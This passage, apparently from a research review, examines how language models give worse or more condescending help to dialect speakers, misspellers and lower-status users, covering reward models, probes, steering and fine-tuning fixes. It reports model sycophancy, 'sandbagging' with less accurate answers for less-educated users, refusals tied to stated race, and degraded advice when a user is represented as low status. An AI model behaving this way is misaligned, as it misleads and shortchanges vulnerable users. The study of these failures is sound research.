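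A model should be worse at predicting a dialect it has seen little of, and *The Dialect Tax* confirms this for nine models that had completed only the first stage of training. On the problems in ReDial, the average chunk of text was about 1.75 times as probable in the standard version as in the African American English one. Memorisation may explain part of this difference, as it may for the accuracy scores on ReDial.

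The study also calculated how training on each problem would change a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. On a scale where 1 means identical changes, two unrelated problems in standard English scored 0.57, while the standard and dialect versions of the same problem scored 0.35. The paper concludes that dialect is harder to learn from. However, deleting 15% of the letters from the standard version gave almost the same score, 0.36, so the result may reflect unfamiliar spelling of any kind. The study trained no models, so it can't show what adding more dialect to the training data would do.

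### How later training standardises replies

Some developers publish a copy of their model after each stage of training, so researchers can see when its behaviour changes. Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) compared these copies for ten model families in *Answering in the User's Variety*. They sent each copy the same requests in several varieties of English and measured how much the replies adopted the user's variety. A score of 0 means the user's variety made no difference to the reply, and a score of 1 means the replies differed as much as the requests did.

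Before fine-tuning, the model OLMo-2-7B scored 0.17 for matching British spelling and 0.41 for matching informal language. After preference training, those scores fell to 0.06 and 0.01. Its score for matching African American English was only 0.02 at the start and about zero after fine-tuning. The later stages of training therefore pushed replies towards standard English for nearly everyone, which doesn't show that training singles out stigmatised dialects.

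To look for a difference that those uniform replies didn't show, Kou and colleagues took pairs of replies with the same content, one in the user's variety and one in standard English, and calculated how preference training had changed the probability of each. After adjusting for how likely the replies already were, they found that the training favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching African American English and Singlish in all ten families.

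The difference was only about 2% per chunk of text. The analysis also compares spelling with grammar and slang, so the difference may have little to do with the prestige of British English. The researchers chose this analysis after the study had begun, and their originally planned analysis gave a clear result for only two families. Even if the difference is real, it concerns the style of replies, not their accuracy.

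### What reward models prefer

A reward model could do more direct harm if it judged replies to some users less accurately, because the chatbot would then learn from worse feedback. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models for this problem. They took 1,843 prompts from a public benchmark, each with one reply labelled as better and one as worse, and checked whether each model gave the better reply the higher score. They then used a program to rewrite the prompts and replies in African American English, and repeated the test.

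The reward models were on average 4 percentage points less accurate in dialect than in standard English, and the drop was significant for 12 of the 17 models. In one case, the user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. In standard English, the reward model scored a refusal above a reply that gave the PIN as "1234", but in dialect it scored the refusal lower.

However, the test rewrote the replies in dialect as well as the prompts, whereas chatbots usually answer dialect in standard English. One prompt, "Where can I euthanize my sick dog?", was the same in both versions, yet the reward model preferred a sympathetic reply when the replies were in standard English and a flat refusal when they were in dialect. The 4-point fall must therefore come partly from misjudging replies in dialect. A more useful test would rewrite only the prompt and leave both replies in standard English.

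Mire and colleagues also gave the models prompts in dialect and compared the scores for a standard English reply and the same reply in dialect. All 17 models scored the standard reply higher, which would train a chatbot to answer in standard English. It is less certain that the models penalize the dialect itself. On 2,365 pairs of texts by human writers, mostly the disputed tweets, six models scored the standard version higher and nine scored the dialect version higher. These texts had no prompts, which makes them unusual inputs for a reward model, but the result leaves open the possibility that clumsy machine-made dialect partly caused the models' lower scores for dialect. In an earlier check, speakers rated one part of the rewriting program at only 3 out of 5 for naturalness.

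*The Dialect Tax* also found no consistent penalty. It had ten reward models score the same correct answer to a question written in standard English and in dialect. On average, scores were higher with standard English for programming problems and with dialect for planning problems, but all the differences were small. They may not affect training, because a reward model learns to rank replies to the same prompt, and its scores for different prompts need not be comparable.

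Human raters could create a gap too. A rater who believes a common myth may prefer a reply that repeats it. If that rater's messages also show signs of little schooling, the model could learn to give less accurate answers to people who write that way. This would explain the "sandbagging" that Perez and colleagues reported in 2022.

Some evidence supports the first step. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which models tended to endorse users' mistaken beliefs, and did so more after fine-tuning. But nobody seems to have shown that raters' mistakes make a model less accurate for uneducated users in particular, so the explanation remains a hypothesis. Similarly, Haq and Saldías attribute Gemma's refusals to users who stated their race to safety training, but they tested only the finished model, so they couldn't tell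 which training stage was responsible.

### What a model represents about its user

If a model treats people differently because of their status, it must represent that status in some form. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for such a representation in Llama 2 Chat 13B, an open model from 2023. They had language models write conversations with imaginary users, including 4,500 with users at three levels of education and 3,000 with users of lower, middle or upper socioeconomic status.

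As a model reads, it turns each chunk of text into a long list of numbers called activations. At the end of each conversation, the researchers added an unfinished sentence stating that the user's education or status "is", and recorded the 5,120 activations at that point. They then trained a probe, a simple formula that estimates from those numbers whether the user belongs to a given group:

*p* = σ(*x* · *θ*)

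Here *x* is the list of activations, *θ* is a list of weights the probe learns, and σ converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. The best probes were right 96% of the time for education and 97% for status on conversations they hadn't seen.

These figures probably overstate how well the model can read real people, because a language model told to play a lower-status user is likely to give plenty of hints. Chen and colleagues also had 19 people chat with the model. After six turns, the probes identified age, gender and education correctly 78% of the time on average. The researchers didn't ask participants about their socioeconomic status. All 19 had degrees, so a probe that always guessed "college" would have been right about everyone's education.

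Chen and colleagues then altered the representation to see whether the answers changed. They trained a second set of probes and added a multiple of a probe's weights to the model's activations while it wrote its reply. For each of 30 questions, they produced one answer with the user represented as high status and one as low status. GPT-4 correctly identified which was which for 29 questions, and for all 30 when they altered education instead.

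Some of the changes were clearly for the worse. The model normally mentioned direct and connecting flights when asked about travel to Hawaii, but with the user set to low status it said there were no direct flights. A participant who wanted a ten-day trip to the Maldives got an eight-day plan after setting the user to low status. Another participant found that changing education or status made the answer much shorter.

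This is good evidence that the representation can affect replies, and it is the only evidence about causes here that directly concerns socioeconomic status. But the researchers chose questions whose answers might depend on the user, and the alteration may be far stronger than anything in an ordinary chat. GPT-4 also judged only whether the two answers fitted different users, not whether one was worse. To learn how much of the real gap comes from this representation, researchers would have to remove it while poorer people use the model and see whether the answers they receive improve.

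### Adding dialect and misspellings to the training text

The most obvious correction is to train models on more of the writing they handle badly. Training on machine-generated dialect text closed most of the gap in RoBERTa, the older model that Ziems and colleagues tested, but results for recent chatbots are less encouraging.

Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026), in *DiaLLM*, gave three open models about 20 million extra chunks of text from 18 regional varieties of English, including Indian, Nigerian and Jamaican English. They then fine-tuned the models on ordinary examples of good replies. To measure the effect, they used a set of language tasks in standard English and in African American English. These are the scores:

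| Model | Standard, before | Dialect, before | Standard, after | Dialect, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 68.4 | 56.1 | 64.0 | 65.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.9 | 43.2 | 49.3 | 43.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 62.8 | 52.8 | 50.8 | 43.7 |

The gap narrowed in all three models, but only Qwen improved much for dialect speakers. Llama's gap narrowed mainly because it got worse at handling standard English, and Gemma got worse at handling both standard English and dialect. A narrower gap therefore doesn't by itself show that a model has improved for dialect speakers.

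It is also doubtful that the dialect text produced Qwen's gain. After training on the extra text but before fine-tuning, all three models scored lower on the dialect tasks than they had at the start. Qwen improved during fine-tuning, which might have had the same effect without the dialect text. Later preference training restored some of the lost ability in other areas, raising Qwen's score on a set of hard reasoning problems from 53.7 to 74.2, slightly above its original score.

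*DialectLLM* reports a much larger gain. Fine-tuning two small models on machine-made conversations raised their accuracy at identifying dialects and responding in them from 30% to about 90%. But the same generator produced the training and test conversations, and the tasks didn't measure whether a model gives correct advice, such as the right deadline for the tenant.

Adding dialect text to the training data can also add caricatures of the dialect. Of the C4 documents in which the native speakers found African American English, they judged 51% unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some were advertisements by companies imitating the dialect. At least 12% of the flagged documents overlapped with hip hop lyrics, which are a poor guide to how people ask practical questions. The native speakers also judged about a quarter of the texts to be stereotyped, though they hardly agreed about which ones.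 Deas and colleagues recommend involving people who speak the dialect in choosing the text, which would cost more than loosening a filter but should avoid some of the caricature.

None of these experiments added misspelled text. Misspellings are easy to generate, but random letter swaps might teach a model little about the mistakes people really make. Messages from users who agree to share them would be better training material.

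### Repairing the preferences

A developer could instead correct the preference data a model learns from. Kou and colleagues found that only 0.6% to 0.8% of the prompts in two public preference datasets triggered their dialect detectors, so reward models and chatbots are trained on very few prompts from people who write in those dialects.

They tried adding pairs in which a reply in the user's dialect counted as better than the same reply in standard English, using direct preference optimisation, which trains the chatbot on the pairs without a separate reward model. On the small model OLMo-2-1B, adding up to 20,000 such pairs had no effect. With 60,000, a third of the total, the model began to match users' dialects, but it also used dialect in replies to people who had written in standard English.

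The researchers then designed a more balanced set, which they call calibrated accommodation pairs. For a user who writes in dialect, a reply with about as much dialect as the user's message ranks above both a standard English reply and one with dialect in every sentence. For a user who writes in standard English, the standard reply ranks above the one with dialect in every sentence.

| | No dialect pairs | One-sided pairs | Balanced pairs |
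|---|---|---|---|
| Matching of the user's dialect (0 to 1) | 0.002 | 0.045 | 0.176 |
| Dialect features per 100 words for standard English users | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.01 |
| Singlish in the reply, relative to the user's | 0 | 2.59 | 0.79 |
| Dialect features per 100 words after a request for standard English | 0 | 0.96 | 0.68 |

The first row covers only dialect features that weren't in the training pairs. Training on the balanced pairs avoided the worst caricature without making the model worse at following other instructions. When Kou and colleagues rebuilt the one-sided pairs with the newer method, the resulting model matched users about as well as the one trained on balanced pairs, but it used over ten times as much Singlish as the users had.

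The balanced pairs still failed three of the five criteria the researchers set in advance. The most troubling failure is in the last row, because a tenant who asks for a letter in standard English should get one. On a larger model, Qwen3-8B, the balanced pairs had almost no effect.

Matching a user's dialect may also be the wrong goal. Deas and colleagues and Mire and colleagues both cite a study in which African American users preferred a chatbot that wrote in standard English. A user who wants help editing a personal story might feel differently, so it seems best to let people choose. To train a model to give better answers, a developer would need different pairs, in which the question is in dialect, both replies are in standard English, and the more accurate and complete reply is marked as better. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether such pairs improve the help dialect speakers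 get.

### Training for the same answer to both versions

Paired tests can also supply training data. Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed methods that teach a model to ignore an irrelevant part of a prompt. They paired a plain question with a version in which the user suggested a wrong answer, then trained the model to answer the second version as it had answered the first. Because the training answers came from the model itself, nobody had to write them.

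This made several Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash less likely to agree with users' mistakes, without lowering their scores on a general knowledge test. Answers from an older model worked less well as training targets because they could pass on that model's weaknesses.

In the tenant's case, a model that gives the right deadline when the question about the deposit is spelled correctly would learn to give the same deadline when the question is misspelled. Nobody seems to have tried this with spelling, dialect or stated poverty. The nearest attempt is *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025), which rewarded a very small Llama model for giving similar job recommendations when prompts differed only in gender. The model's answers became more consistent, but that doesn't mean they were good.

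Irpan and colleagues also tried training the model's activations to match instead of its words. This reduced agreement with users' mistakes equally well, but they could apply it only to the identical text at the end of the two prompts. It would suit a stated cue such as Jimmy's biography, which comes before an unchanged question. Two spellings of the same question may share almost no text at the end, so training on the words looks more promising for cues in how a user writes.

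The method has two likely drawbacks. If a typo has changed a number in a maths problem, training the model to give the original answer teaches it to guess what the user meant when it should ask. Training on identical replies could also make the model less likely to answer in simple English when a user needs that. A developer could instead require the same content in both replies and let the wording vary, but someone would then have to check each pair.

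Rewriting the user's message before the model sees it, as in *Prompt Privilege*, avoids retraining. But it also removes the dialect, so the model can't respond to how the user writes.

### Changing the activations directly

Developers can also use activation steering, which changes a model's activations as it runs but leaves its weights unchanged. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tested this on six open models in July 2026. After the tweet fragment "But I ain't doing no dishes", for example, five of the six were more likely to continue with "I'm going to stay in my room" than with "Imma stay in my room".

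The researchers ran 7,000 pairs of texts through each model, in African American English and in standard English, and averaged the difference in activations. This gave a direction that points from standard English towards the dialect. They then found the four layers of the model that most affected its preference, and added the direction there:

*h*′ = *h* + *βwv*

In this formula, *h* is the original activations, *v* is the direction, *w* gives more weight to the layers that matter most, and *β* sets the overall strength.

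When the context was in dialect, the unaltered models chose the dialect continuation 38% of the time on average. Fine-tuning raised this to 48% and steering to 60%. Steering raised the rate by 18 to 24 points in every model, compared with 6 to 12 for fine-tuning, and also worked better than prompting. When the context was in standard English, the models still chose the standard continuation about as often as before.

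The measured side effects were mostly small. Scores on general knowledge and maths changed by at most 2.5 points. Five of the models became less than 5% worse at predicting standard English, but Phi-3 became 19% worse. Three native speakers compared 200 pairs of continuations without knowing which came from the steered model. They judged the steered ones to be exaggerated in 5% of cases and the originals in 35%, so steering seems to have reduced caricature. But the speakers were members of the research team, and independent readers might be less favourable.

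These results measure a preference for one dialect over another, not the quality of help. A model can write "Imma" and still misread a question about a lease. The test closest to measuring understanding had the models label posts as positive, negative or neutral. Steering raised agreement between the labels for the dialect and standard versions of a post by 4 to 14 points. But matching labels can both be wrong, and Llama 3.1 70B still labelled the two versions differently in about a third of the pairs.

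Steering could instead target how the model represents the user. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) used probes to steer models away from stereotyped guesses about a user and towards what the user had said. This was highly effective, but the study steered the models only while asking them test questions, not during the conversations themselves, so it doesn't show that anyone would get better advice.

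Chen and colleagues gave users the controls, through a panel that showed the model's guesses and let people correct them. Participants liked having this control, and one woman found that she got better answers after setting her gender to male. But seven of the 19 worried about their privacy, and one pointed out that a poor person might not enjoy having to mark their own status as "low". It also seems unfair to make the people who get worse answers responsible for fixing the problem. A developer could set the guess to "unknown" for everyone, but the model might then stop adapting in ways that users want, such as recommending cheaper flights to someone who has mentioned a tight budget.

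### What developers promise

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules for how their models should behave. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec tell models to treat users similarly whatever their demographic details and to avoid demeaning or patronising language. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution lists condescension about people's ability to handle information or make their own decisions among the faults Claude should avoid, and fair and equal treatment among the values Claude should weigh.

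Claude 3 Opus's replies to Alexei and Jimmy would fail these standards. But a rule against condescension only helps if training and testing include messages from the people most likely to be talked down to. A model tested only on messages in tidy standard English could pass and still talk down to the tenant.

Neither company appears to have published a test of whether its models become less accurate or more condescending when users misspell words, write in dialect or mention a low income. OpenAI's study of names by Eloundou and colleagues comes closest, but it left out socioeconomic status and writing style. Both companies have reported scores on BBQ, which includes questions about rich and poor people. BBQ tests whether a model stereotypes the people described in a question, so a model could get a perfect score and still give worse answers to poor users.
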